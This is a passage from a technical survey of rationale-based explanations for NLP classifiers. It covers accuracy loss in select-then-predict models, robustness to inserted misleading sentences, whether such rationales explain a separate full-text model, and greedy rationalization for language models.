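The older design lost 20 points on the medical trials. It improved considerably when Jain and colleagues also trained its selector on words that people had marked, so at least part of the loss came from the weak training signal. The selector tended to keep everything or nothing, so they also had to cut its rationales to the right length before testing. This put the design at some disadvantage, because its predictor had not necessarily trained on rationales of that length.

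*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) reduced FRESH's loss on SST while keeping the same 20% limit. Choosing words by attention gave an F1 of 81.1 out of 100, the same as in 2020. Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients raised it to 87.7, compared with 90.1 for the full text. Most of the nine-point loss therefore came from choosing the wrong three words, and the limit accounts for at most 2.4 points.

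The best scoring method is hard to predict. Chrysostomou and Aletras expected methods with better sufficiency and comprehensiveness to produce more accurate FRESH models, but found a statistically significant correlation in only four cases.

### The same gap as relative error

A loss of a few points looks small next to a score of 0.90, but it can be large compared with the errors the full-text model makes. If we treat 1 minus the score as the error, the relative increase is

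(full-text score − rationale score) / (1 − full-text score)

On SST, FRESH's drop from 0.90 to 0.81 raises the error from 0.10 to 0.19, an increase of 90%. On Movies, the drop from 0.95 to 0.94 raises the error from 0.05 to 0.06, an increase of 20%. The Movies drop could easily be due to chance, because the ranges across seeds overlap almost completely.

Jacovi and Goldberg collected increases in error for three designs, using published results where they could and running the other comparisons themselves. The table shows the percentage increase over a full-text model, and a dash means they gave no figure.

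| Dataset | Lei and colleagues' design | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, two grades | 22.65 | 3.31 | 90.0 |
| SST, three grades | 7.09 | 0 | 17.82 |
| SST, five grades | 9.85 | 2.97 | 13.45 |
| AG News | 33.33 | 199.02 | 50.0 |
| IMDB | 22.23 | 12.63 | 14.66 |
| Evidence Inference | 36.59 | 85.19 | 9.76 |
| MultiRC | 31.43 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Movies | 160.0 | – | 20.0 |
| Beer reviews | 37.93 | 13.64 | – |

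They warn that the architectures differ across the table, so it doesn't show which design is best. In the first row, for example, the oldest design looks much better than FRESH, but Jain and colleagues' scores for that design on BERT, 0.74 against 0.90, give a 160% increase in error. Some other entries don't match the 2020 scores either. For Evidence Inference, those scores imply increases of 74% for the older design and 19% for FRESH. The table is good evidence that some loss of accuracy is common, but it doesn't reliably show how large the loss is.

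### Cases with little or no loss

The same table contains two zeros. The survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes the original design of Lei and colleagues as performing about as well as it would with the full text, while mostly keeping no more than 30% of it. Dai and Goebel found that BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews fell only from 91.4% with the full text to 91.2% with a tenth of it.

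But a small loss can also mean that the full-text model had little accuracy to lose. On MultiRC, FRESH scored 0.67 and the full-text BERT model 0.68. Jain and colleagues found that people judged the answers correctly 69% of the time when shown the passages FRESH had selected, compared with 65% for random passages and 87% for passages marked by other people. FRESH had missed much of the evidence that people could use, but the full-text model was apparently not making good use of it either. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) similarly concludes that the value of a rationale depends strongly on the task and on the model or person using it.

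#### New domains

Selection might help a model on a new kind of text if it removes patterns that hold only in the training data. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained models on six sets of reviews and tested each on two other sets, for instance training on film reviews and testing on restaurant reviews. In 9 of the 12 combinations, HardKuma's F1 did not differ significantly from that of a similar recurrent network trained on full texts. For FRESH with its best scoring methods, this was true in 5 of 12.

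| Trained on → tested on | Full text (recurrent) | HardKuma | Full text (BERT) | FRESH (attention × gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB → IMDB | 87.4 | 82.0 | 91.1 | 87.9 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 41.0 | 47.2 | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| Amazon groceries → Amazon instruments | 55.9 | 57.4 | 64.5 | 63.8 |
| Yelp → SST | 80.4 | 72.4 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 84.5 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 78.0 |

HardKuma's nine ties are limited evidence of its accuracy. Each average comes from only five runs, so the statistical test can miss real differences, and Chrysostomou and Aletras describe even 47.2 against 41.0 as comparable. HardKuma was also compared with a weaker model. FRESH, using the better of its two best scoring methods, scored higher than HardKuma in 16 of the 18 tests, including those on familiar text. The models trained on Yelp did badly on film reviews, which Chrysostomou and Aletras attribute to selectors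 that had learned Yelp-specific words from its very large training set.

#### Added noise

A selector could also protect the predictor from irrelevant or misleading text. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tests this by adding a sentence to each text without changing the correct label. Adding random words or a sentence from Wikipedia lowered scores by only one or two points. The researchers also added deliberately misleading sentences, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive review of a beer's appearance. They compared ordinary BERT with two select-then-predict models: SPECTRA, and VIB, which uses Gumbel-softmax to choose its mask. The table shows scores in percent before and after adding the misleading sentence.

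| Task | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| Judging answers (MultiRC) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| Finding answers (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer, appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotels, cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Under attack, the select-then-predict models lost fewer points than the full-text model on four of the five tasks. On the beer reviews, SPECTRA was slightly more accurate than the full-text model even before the attack, and the full-text model then fell below the 68.9% it could have scored by always guessing the more common label. On SQuAD, both select-then-predict models lost fewer points but were still less accurate than the full-text model after the attack, because they had started so far behind.

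The hotel result shows the effect of a selector that selects the misleading words. When Chen and colleagues added a sentence like "My car is dirty" to hotel reviews, VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. In the beer reviews, it selected words like "horrible" from the added sentence only 20.5% of the time. Position also made a large difference on SQuAD, where VIB scored 72.1 when the misleading sentence came last and 40.9 when it came first.

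SQuAD has no human-marked evidence, so Chen and colleagues treated the sentence containing the correct answer as the evidence. Training VIB to select that sentence raised its score on the original texts from 77.1 to 86.5, almost as high as the full-text model, so most of the original loss came from selecting the wrong sentences. But it still scored only 56.5 under attack. Chen and colleagues had more success against attacks when they inserted random Wikipedia sentences during training and penalised the selector for choosing them, which raised VIB's score under attack on fact-checking from 82.6 to 87.0.

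These tests measure whether the label stays the same, but the rationale may still change. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) reports attacks that substantially changed the selected words without changing the prediction. Training the models to keep their predictions stable did little to stabilise their rationales.

### Learning to select from a larger model

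Dai and Goebel think that small models suffer most from the mutual dependence of selector and predictor, which they call a chicken-and-egg problem. Their method, REKD, lets a small select-then-predict model, the student, imitate a larger one, the teacher. Leaving out the weights of individual terms, the student minimises

0.3 × (prediction loss + length penalty) + 0.7 × (selection mismatch + label mismatch)

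The selection mismatch measures how far the student's probabilities of keeping each word are from the teacher's, and the label mismatch does the same for the probabilities of each label. Both models use Gumbel-softmax with a temperature that falls from 5 to 0.1 during training, so the student imitates the teacher's soft choices at first and nearly binary ones by the end.

The table gives average accuracies over ten runs, in percent. The rationales contain about 10% of each film review or 15% of each picture.

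| Task and student | Full input | Rationale, no teacher | Rationale, REKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT Small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| IMDB, BERT Mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| Pictures in 10 classes, medium model | 98.1 | 88.9 | 96.8 |
| Pictures in 10 classes, smallest model | 96.8 | 79.7 | 93.6 |
| Pictures in 20 classes, medium model | 94.4 | 77.9 | 84.5 |
| Pictures in 20 classes, smallest model | 90.3 | 64.5 | 77.7 |

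With ten classes, REKD recovers 7.9 of the 9.2 points that the medium model had lost, without giving the predictor any more of the picture, so most of that loss was a failure of training. With 20 classes, REKD still leaves the same model 9.9 points below its full-picture accuracy, with an error rate of 15.5% instead of 5.6%. The teacher's accuracy also falls, from 94.7% with whole pictures to 83.0% with rationales, so it can do little to help the student close the rest of the gap.

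On film reviews, both students did better with a tenth of the text than with all of it. But the full-text students had no teacher, so this doesn't show that selection itself improves accuracy. A full-text student with a full-text teacher might do even better, and the larger BERT model reached 91.4% on full texts.

Dai and Goebel also tested which part of the teaching matters. For the medium model with ten classes, imitating only the teacher's selections gave 96.7% accuracy, almost the full benefit. Imitating only its label probabilities gave 70.2%, which is worse than having no teacher. A student taught by a select-then-predict model of its own size reached 91.1%, so most of the gain came from the larger model's better selections rather than from easier training.

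### Why accuracy does not vouch for the rationale

Dai and Goebel judge rationales by the accuracy they allow at a given length, which they consider more objective than agreement with human annotations. Scoring by agreement would penalise a rationale that faithfully exposes a bias, such as a model's use of a hospital's name to predict cancer.

This is a good objection to relying on human marks, but high accuracy doesn't show that the selected words are informative. The predictor receives the words and any gaps between them, so the mask itself may carry the label, as in a Trojan explanation. Jethani and colleagues' single pixels, which gave 96% accuracy on handwritten digits, would look like an extraordinary success if judged by accuracy alone. Dai and Goebel acknowledge that hidden codes remain possible. They expect imitation to make it harder for a student model to invent one, although the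 student could presumably copy a code its teacher already uses.

Liu and colleagues explain how selection can turn a meaningless word into a clue. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative beer reviews, and each contains a full stop. The selector happens to keep a full stop in 90 of the positive reviews and 10 of the negative ones. Then

P(positive | the review contains a full stop) = 100/200 = 0.5

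P(positive | the selector kept a full stop) = 90/100 = 0.9

The predictor learns the second probability and becomes accurate, which rewards the selector for keeping full stops in positive reviews. The selector created this correlation, so it isn't a flaw in the data.

To detect this, Liu and colleagues add an attacker, a second selector that picks words to make the predictor choose the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. They then train the predictor to assign both labels equal probability when it receives the attacker's selection, which removes the reward for encoding the label this way.

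Another check is to give the full text to a predictor trained only on rationales. If it has learned what the words mean, it should still get most labels right, whereas a predictor that relies on the position of a single word should fail. The predictor in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* passed this test in most cases. A predictor with a dominant selector could also pass, because it too uses the meaning of the words.

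## Why a constrained model's rationale need not explain an unconstrained model

To avoid losing accuracy, someone might keep the unconstrained model f for predictions and train a separate select-then-predict model for rationales. Even when both models output "negative" for a review, the rationale may not be f's reason, because the select-then-predict design only guarantees which words reach its own predictor p.

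The unconstrained model computes f(x), while the constrained model computes p(s(x) ⊙ x), where the selector s chooses the words that the predictor p receives. The two models have separate parameters. In the standard design, s and p are trained on the texts and their true labels, without using f. Replacing f with a model that relies on completely different words would therefore leave the rationales unchanged. The rationales can match the words f relies on only if the data happen to lead both models to the same words.

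### Two cues for one label

Imagine a collection of film reviews, half of them negative. Every negative review contains the word "dull" and the rating "two stars", and every positive review contains "superb" and "five stars". No review contains a cue for the other label. (All figures for this collection are invented.)

The unconstrained model f has learned to use the rating and ignores both adjectives. The constrained model has learned to use the adjectives, so s selects "dull" or "superb" and p predicts the label from that word. Both models label every review correctly.

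The selector could choose "dull" simply because it is a shorter cue. Under Lei and colleagues' penalties, keeping one word in the middle of a text adds 0.0015 to the training loss, while keeping two adjacent words adds 0.0018. ("Two" alone wouldn't be enough, since a positive review might mention "two hours".) Nothing in f's training favours the shorter cue.

Here is how f responds to different versions of a negative review:

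| Text that f reads | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| The full review | 0.98 |
| The review without "dull" | 0.98 |
| The review without "two stars" | 0.50 |
| Only "dull" | 0.50 |
| Only "two stars" | 0.98 |

For f, the rationale "dull" has a comprehensiveness of 0.98 − 0.98 = 0 and a sufficiency of 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48, so it does badly on both measures. "Two stars" has a comprehensiveness of 0.48 and a sufficiency of 0, so it does well on both. Yet "dull" is a faithful account of what p received.

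Comparing the two models' labels on this collection would never reveal the difference. If the website moved the ratings out of the text, however, the constrained model would work as before, while f would do no better than guessing. A developer who had taken "dull" as the reason for f's label would have expected f to keep working.

### What accuracy implies about agreement

Real models make mistakes, and not always the same ones. Suppose f is right 90% of the time and the constrained model 81% of the time. (These figures resemble the F1 scores of the full-text model and FRESH on sentences from film reviews.) With two labels, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If B is the share of texts that both get wrong, then

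disagreement = (0.10 − B) + (0.19 − B) = 0.29 − 2B

B lies between 0 and 0.10, so the models disagree on between 9% and 29% of texts. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on about 25%. The actual figure is probably lower, because some texts are hard for any model.

When the constrained model and the unconstrained model f disagree on a text, the rationale supports a decision that f did not make. If f outputs "positive" and the constrained model outputs "negative" on the basis of "drags", then "drags" does not explain f's output. This can happen even if the models are equally accurate, since two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of texts.

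Anyone can find disagreements by running both models and comparing the labels, without knowing which label is correct. The remaining 71% to 91% of texts are harder, because the labels match but the reasons may differ, as with "dull" and "two stars".

### Similar models that rely on different words

Models can differ in this way even when their designers try to make them alike. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 20 recurrent networks to sort news stories by topic. The networks had the same architecture and received the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting parameters. Their average accuracy was 0.91 and their output probabilities were nearly indistinguishable.

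The researchers explained each network with five post hoc methods and compared two networks only on texts to which both gave the same label. One measure was how many of the 11 highest-scoring words the two explanations shared. Across the news stories and three datasets of numerical measurements, they report "very high diversity in most cases". A select-then-predict model differs from the unconstrained model f in its architecture and training objective as well as its starting parameters, so there is even less reason to expect its rationale to match an explanation of f.

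Some of this diversity could come from the explanation methods. LIME, for example, can give different scores each time it runs on the same model if it uses too few altered copies of the text. Müller and colleagues found that a popular software library's default of 50 copies was too low for many models, so they used 300. Using more copies reduces this variation, but the scores can still misdescribe the model.

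Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, ran a more direct test that doesn't depend on word scores being right. They looked for small sets of words that were enough on their own for a model to reach the same decision. Their procedure masks words one at a time, always choosing the word whose removal lowers the model's output least, until every word is masked. It then restores the words in reverse order until the output passes a threshold, which was 0.85 for a strongly positive rating of a beer's aroma.

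Two networks predicted aroma ratings from reviews about equally well. On new reviews, the recurrent network's predictions had a correlation of 0.756 with the true ratings. The convolutional network, which looked for patterns in short runs of words, had a correlation of 0.741. But the words that were enough for one network to make its prediction were typically not enough for the other. The convolutional network often relied on general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice", while the recurrent one made more use of combinations such as "complex" with "aroma".

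The test was strict. Each set of words was only just large enough for its own network, so even a slightly lower output from the other network counted as a failure. For the recurrent network, the median set contained 3.9% of the review. Select-then-predict models often keep 10% or 20% of the text, so another model is more likely to be able to use their selections.

Even a larger set of relevant words can fail to reproduce a model's prediction. Carter and colleagues also gave the recurrent network only the sentences that people had marked as describing the aroma. For one review, its output fell from 0.93 to about 0.62. The marked sentences were good evidence about the beer, but the network had based much of its prediction on something else.

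### What predictors make of random fragments

A constrained model may also use words that are not evidence for the label. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on random fragments of beer reviews. It got about 95% of its training labels right, while the full-text predictor got only about 58% right on the same fragments. The first predictor's success on the fragments is therefore no evidence about how the full-text predictor works.

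The 58% is hard to interpret, however, because the fragments may have contained little evidence or the full-text predictor may have performed poorly on unfamiliar, mutilated texts. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) warns that testing a full-text model on reduced texts mixes these two effects, and compares such a model with one both trained and tested on reduced texts. Liu and colleagues come close to this comparison with the predictor they trained on fragments, which still did badly on new fragments. This supports the view that the fragments contained little evidence. But a predictor that has memorised accidental patterns in its training data may also miss evidence, so unfamiliarity could still account for part of the 58%.

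#### How selection biases the sample

In this experiment, the selector wasn't trained to predict labels, so its training didn't reward associating particular words with them. Ordinary joint training does, and the selector can make even a full stop predict a positive label by keeping full stops mostly in positive reviews.

Liu and colleagues trace this to an assumption in earlier work, which treated the selected words and their labels as a fair sample of the data. The resulting bias comes from the selection, unlike a bias in the original data, which f could also learn. They used a version of the beer reviews from which Lei and colleagues had already removed known misleading correlations. Full stops appear in both positive and negative reviews, so a model that reads whole reviews cannot learn the connection that selection created. A full stop can therefore be a faithful rationale for p and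 have nothing to do with f's prediction.

#### An attack that exposes the bias

Liu and colleagues counter this with their attacker, the second selector, which is trained to mislead p. They train p to output equal probabilities for whatever the attacker picks. If p relies on real praise, a thoroughly negative review contains nothing for the attacker to pick.

One worry is that a negative review may contain some real praise, which p would then learn to ignore. Liu and colleagues show that it won't ignore it completely. Suppose s keeps a phrase in a positive reviews and the attacker picks it in b negative ones. The cost for p is lowest when

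P(positive | phrase) = (a + b/2) / (a + b)

If s keeps "lovely smell" in 100 positive reviews and the attacker finds it in 20 negative ones, the result is 110/120, or about 0.92. The result is at least 0.75 as long as b is no larger than a.

The same formula gives 0.75 for a full stop that s keeps in 100 positive reviews and the attacker picks in 100 negative ones. In theory, then, full stops still have some value to the selector under the remedy, but real praise becomes a better choice because it is rarer in negative reviews and the attacker can't use it as often.

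The table shows how well the rationales matched human marks (F1) before and after adding the attacker to Lei and colleagues' design. The researchers tested the hotel reviews at only one length.

| Reviews | About 10% selected | About 20% selected | About 30% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 → 57.8 | 72.1 → 76.2 | 65.7 → 73.3 |
| Beer, aroma | 63.7 → 66.6 | 49.8 → 54.5 | 52.0 → 57.0 |
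| Beer, palate | 58.7 → 62.0 | 58.8 → 59.7 | 41.5 → 43.7 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 → 51.7 | – | – |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 → 47.1 | – | – |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 → 36.4 | – | – |

The attacker improved F1 in all twelve comparisons, and again in all twelve when the researchers added it to FR, which has a shared encoder. They used a single random seed for all the text experiments, so the consistent direction of the gains is more convincing than the size of any one. For hotel location, FR's F1 rose only from 57.1 to 57.3.

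The attacker often succeeded against the original design. After p was trained to resist this attacker, about half of the attacks on the beer reviews succeeded, which is what we would expect if the attacker's words gave p no useful information. However, a different attacker might succeed more often.

The remedy makes rationales more plausible and removes some patterns that only p could have learned, but it doesn't involve f. In the two-cue collection, "dull" is real evidence, so it would survive the attack, but it would still be the wrong explanation of f.

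### Explaining a label or explaining a model

Liu and colleagues distinguish "data-centric" explanations, which describe how a text relates to its label regardless of which model makes the prediction, from "model-centric" explanations, which describe what a particular model has learned. They see select-then-predict models as a way to produce data-centric explanations. In the two-cue collection, "dull" and "two stars" both explain why a review is labeled negative, but only "two stars" explains f's output.

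Data-centric explanations can be useful even when they don't match the reasoning of any existing classifier. Liu and colleagues, for example, suggest extracting rationales from a specialised dataset and using them to fine-tune a large language model, which could keep biased or irrelevant material out of its training and reduce memory use. But whether a rationale matches f's reasoning matters a great deal to a developer debugging f or a person disputing its decision.

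#### The same choice for word scores

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction for Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. The calculation reveals the inputs in random order and credits each with the average change in expected output when it is revealed. This requires an assumption about the inputs not yet revealed.

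The *observational* approach infers the unknown features from the data. In our collection, a review with "dull" always has two stars, so once we know a review contains "dull", we expect f to output 0.98. The *interventional* approach instead puts "dull" into a review whose rating we draw at random, and half the time that rating will be five stars. If f outputs 0.02 for five stars, the average is 0.50, the same as before we knew about "dull".

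The output for a negative review is 0.48 above the average of 0.50. The two approaches divide this difference as follows:

| Approach | Credit for "dull" | Credit for "two stars" |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Interventional | 0 | 0.48 |

The observational approach gives half the credit to a word that f ignores. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The observational approach also gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model, because it correlates with inputs that were.

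"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose of the explanation. A person who has been refused a loan needs to know what would change the prediction of the bank's model. In a simulation with real loan data, changing the features that the interventional values ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much more than changing those that the observational values ranked highest.

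A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response has a different problem, because a model may use only one of several correlated genes. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and here the observational ranking found more of the 40. They still think being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself.

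According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), one group recommends interventional values for almost every use, while another objects that computing them requires running the model on combinations of features that never occur. A review containing both "dull" and "five stars" is one such combination. This objection is a version of the out-of-distribution problem.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for estimating each feature's importance when nobody can query the model. The method uses only the data and the model's predictions, and the paper concludes that such an explanation can only be true to the data. An ordinary select-then-predict model has even less information about f, because it learns from the true labels instead of f's predictions.

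#### The reverse mistake

Reading an explanation of one model as a fact about the data is just as risky. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares post hoc explanations of ten models with nearly identical accuracy. One of the 20 features ranked first in importance for one model and eleventh for another, so an analyst with a single model could have drawn either conclusion about that feature.

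In the two-cue collection, f relies on the rating and the constrained model selects "dull", but neither fact shows that the other cue is uninformative. So even as an explanation of the data, the constrained model's rationale is only one of several possibilities.

### The two models inside FRESH

FRESH uses both an unconstrained support model, which reads full texts, and a new constrained predictor, which reads only snippets. Jain and colleagues claim faithfulness only for the new predictor.

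FRESH connects the rationale to the unconstrained model more closely than joint training does, since it selects snippets using the support model's own scores. But the support model could be f from the two-cue example, with attention that happens to be highest on "dull" even though its output depends on the rating. FRESH would then keep "dull", and the new predictor would learn to use it and label every review correctly. We couldn't tell from its perfect accuracy that the scores had misidentified the cue f uses.

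Evaluating the two kinds of explanation differently can hide this problem. Chrysostomou and Aletras note that researchers typically test post hoc explanations by removing words from the input of the model being explained. For select-then-predict models, Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend measuring the accuracy of a classifier trained only on the rationales. In the example, "dull" would get a comprehensiveness of zero on the first test and the best possible result on the second. A good FRESH score therefore can't replace a test on the support model.

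If an organisation replaces the support model with the new predictor, it hardly matters that the snippets may not explain the support model, because they show what the model in use received. It does matter if the support model goes on making the decisions and the organisation presents the snippets as the reasons for them. Jain and colleagues mention the worry that a classifier may exploit sensitive features such as gender. If a snippet contains no reference to gender, the new predictor received none, but the support model may still have used one from elsewhere in the text.

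### What would justify the transfer

One has to test a constrained model's rationale on f to find out whether it also explains f. The two models must at least agree on the label, and the rationale should do well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, both computed with f's probabilities. Neither measure depends on where the rationale came from, so the same test works for a rationale from a selector, a person or a random draw. As Shanklin and colleagues set out formally, sufficiency uses only the explained model's outputs for the full text and for the retained words. Comparing the rationale with random selections of the same length is useful because a rationale that covers most of the text will do well on both measures whatever it contains.

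If the rationale does well on both, f can reach its prediction from these words and also depends on them, at least as far as its outputs on shortened texts can show. This would be good evidence that the rationale explains f's prediction, although it wouldn't show how f combines the words. Once f's output for the full text is known, the test takes only two more runs of f, so every rationale a user receives could come with its own test result. That would help a person who wants to know about one decision more than an average over many reviews would.

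Few tests of this kind have been published. Carter and colleagues moved sets of words between models, but both models were ordinary networks and the test covered only sufficiency. Liu and colleagues gave a full-text model random fragments rather than rationales from a properly trained selector. Neither study measured both the sufficiency and the comprehensiveness of a constrained model's rationales on a separate unconstrained model, so it is largely unknown how often such rationales transfer in practice.

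Some systems use a full-text model when training the selector. A2R, for example, trains its two predictors to produce similar outputs. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* argues that matching outputs don't guarantee matching inputs. The two-cue collection is an extreme case, since one model uses "dull", the other uses "two stars", and their labels always agree.

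The paper's own system, DAR, first trains a predictor on full texts, then freezes it and uses it to score rationales while training the selector. If f were the frozen predictor in our example, it would output a probability of only 0.50 when given "dull", and training would push the selector towards "two stars". DAR improved agreement with human marks by up to 8.6 points of F1 over earlier methods.

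That result again concerns plausibility, and a rationale may be sufficient for f's prediction without being necessary for it. But a selector trained this way at least receives information about f. The paper describes DAR as a combination of self-explaining and post hoc methods, which seems right, because a rationale can explain f only if f is used to choose or test it.

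## Training a full-text model so that it can be explained

Testing a rationale on the unconstrained model f can be unreliable because f learned from whole texts and may react oddly to fragments. If developers can still train f, they can use several methods that change its training so that people can find or check explanations more reliably. The model still predicts from the full text, which avoids the loss of accuracy that comes from discarding words, but there is no guarantee that unselected words had no part in the final prediction.

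### Predicting first and checking afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a procedure called *predict-select-verify*:

1. The model predicts a label from the full text.
2. A selector proposes a rationale.
3. The same model reads only the rationale. The rationale passes if the model outputs the same label again.

For the festival review, f outputs "positive" with a probability of 0.92. On "acting is superb" alone the probability is 0.90, so this rationale passes. (All figures for the review are invented, as before.)

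Jacovi and Goldberg write that people may interpret a rationale either as a summary on which the model based its decision or as evidence for a decision it had already made. Predict-select-verify provides only evidence, and the final check guarantees that the model treats the selected text as evidence for its decision. The model chooses the label before the selector starts, so the selector cannot pass on a hidden label or lower the accuracy.

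This rules out a dominant selector in the strict sense, but a rationale can still mislead. "Festival" alone gives a probability of 0.70, so it passes too, and f relied on it much more than on the praise. A selector biased toward respectable-looking words would show "acting is superb" and leave out "festival". Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that a passing rationale need not contain all the evidence. The check still excludes words that f can't use. In the two-cue collection, where f relies on star ratings, "dull" alone leaves f at 0.50, which doesn't support "negative".

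Since many rationales may pass, Jacovi and Goldberg look for ones that answer a question people actually have. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Suppose the model outputs label c and a user expected label c′. The user marks some words, h, that seem to support c′. If the model outputs c′ when it reads only h, a search then looks for

the shortest rationale that contains h and for which the model outputs c

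The added words are enough to tip the decision from c′ back to c.

In one example, BERT classified a business story as science and technology. The story reported that a software flaw in Siemens mobile phones might hurt the company's profits. Without the headline, BERT would have chosen "business", but adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" was enough to restore the wrong label. A developer can see from this that the problem was in the headline rather than the body of the story. Jacovi and Goldberg give only a handful of such examples, and they don't measure their model's accuracy or how often the explanations help.

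Zheng and colleagues object that this procedure runs the model on sentences with words missing. Such sentences are unlike the training data, so the outputs may be arbitrary. The basic check has the same problem. When Feng and colleagues shortened their question about Tesla to "did", the model gave the same answer with higher confidence, so "did" would pass the check.

Jacovi and Goldberg's design partly addresses this problem. They use BERT, which was first trained to fill in masked words, and they include randomly masked texts when they fine-tune it for the task. This should help the model handle fragments, but they don't test whether it does.

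### Finding the smallest sufficient set of words

*Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar check to language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Each predicted word needs its own rationale, taken from the words before it. A select-then-predict design would be impractical here because these models reuse their internal representations from one prediction to the next. A word hidden from one prediction could still influence it through a representation computed for another.

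Let y be the word that the model predicts from the full context. The goal is to find a set of context words S that solves this problem:

minimise the size of S, provided that y is the model's most likely next word given S

A context of 20 words already has more than a million subsets. The problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case exactly. Vafa and colleagues therefore use an approximation called *greedy rationalization*:

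1. Start with the word just before the prediction, which the model needs in order to predict anything.
2. Try adding each of the remaining words, and keep the one that makes y most probable.
3. Repeat until y is the model's most likely next word.

In their example, the context contains "The", "loud", "and", "hungry" and "dogs", and the next word is "bark". The rationale so far is "dogs", and the algorithm tries each possible addition:

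| Word added to "dogs" | Probability that "bark" comes next |
|---|---|
| loud | 0.41 |
| hungry | 0.13 |
| The | 0.04 |
| and | 0.03 |

The algorithm adds "loud". If no other next word has a probability above 0.41, it stops and the rationale is "loud dogs". Otherwise it tries "The", "and" and "hungry" again, this time with "loud dogs". The search always ends, because the full context is sufficient by definition.

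More than one set of words can be sufficient. For the earlier classifier that outputs "positive" whenever a review contains "superb" or "wonderful", each word alone is a smallest sufficient set if the review contains both. Vafa and colleagues require only one solution, so a reader who sees "superb" can't tell that "wonderful" would also have been sufficient. The greedy search can also miss the smallest set, for instance when two words are informative only in combination. In 40 cases where an exhaustive search was feasible, the greedy rationales were about 1.2 times as long as the shortest possible ones.

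#### Word dropout

Greedy rationalization needs a model that makes sensible predictions from incomplete contexts, and ordinary language models often don't. When GPT-2, a language model from 2019, received a single "the" from anywhere but the start of a text, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". Vafa and colleagues correct this by training the model further with random words hidden, a method called *word dropout*, so that it learns to predict from partial contexts.

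The effect appears in an artificial language in which each text has 17 random zeros and ones followed by whichever digit occurred more often. A model's prediction of the last digit should be uncertain when it is given only a few of the others. The predictions of the model trained with word dropout reflected this uncertainty, while those of the model trained on whole texts did not.

Training has to include contexts with nearly all the words hidden, because a good rationale may well have fewer than ten tokens (words or parts of words). If every subset of the context is equally likely, most subsets contain about half of the words. GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens, and the chance of drawing a subset with fewer than ten would be below 10⁻²⁸⁴. Vafa and colleagues therefore show the model the full context half of the time. In the other half, they draw a length first, with all lengths equally likely,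 and then pick that many tokens at random.

This extra training took 15 hours on a single graphics processor and did not make the models worse at their normal task. GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts new text, fell from 18.3 to 17.1. Vafa and colleagues think it improved because the new training texts resembled the test texts. A translation model scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations, both with and without word dropout.

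To see whether the rationales contained irrelevant words, they gave GPT-2 short passages with a distracting aside. In one, a traveller lands in Japan, mentions a terrifying dream, and then names the capital. They used only passages that GPT-2 completed correctly both with and without the aside. Greedy rationales averaged 7.1 tokens, and 43% of them contained nothing from the aside. For comparison, they ranked the words in six ways, using gradients or attention, and added words in that order until GPT-2 gave the right answer. Of these six methods, the one with the shortest rationales averaged 14.5 tokens, and none avoided the aside in more than 13% of its rationales.

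The greedy method was clearly better, but more than half of its rationales still included part of an aside that made no difference to the answer. The comparison of lengths also favours it, because only it searches for short sufficient sets. On 107 story passages with human-marked words, greedy rationales had an F1 of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the best alternative. After the first five tokens, however, average attention matched the human marks better than the greedy method did. Average attention fell behind because it had to add many more words before GPT-2 made the right prediction.

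A greedy rationale identifies words that are enough for the fine-tuned model to make its prediction, but it does not show whether the model would have predicted something else without them.

### Masked fine-tuning

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) train classifiers in a similar way, but their aim is to make deletion tests trustworthy, so that people can test any explanation on the same model that makes the decisions. The training doesn't produce explanations itself.

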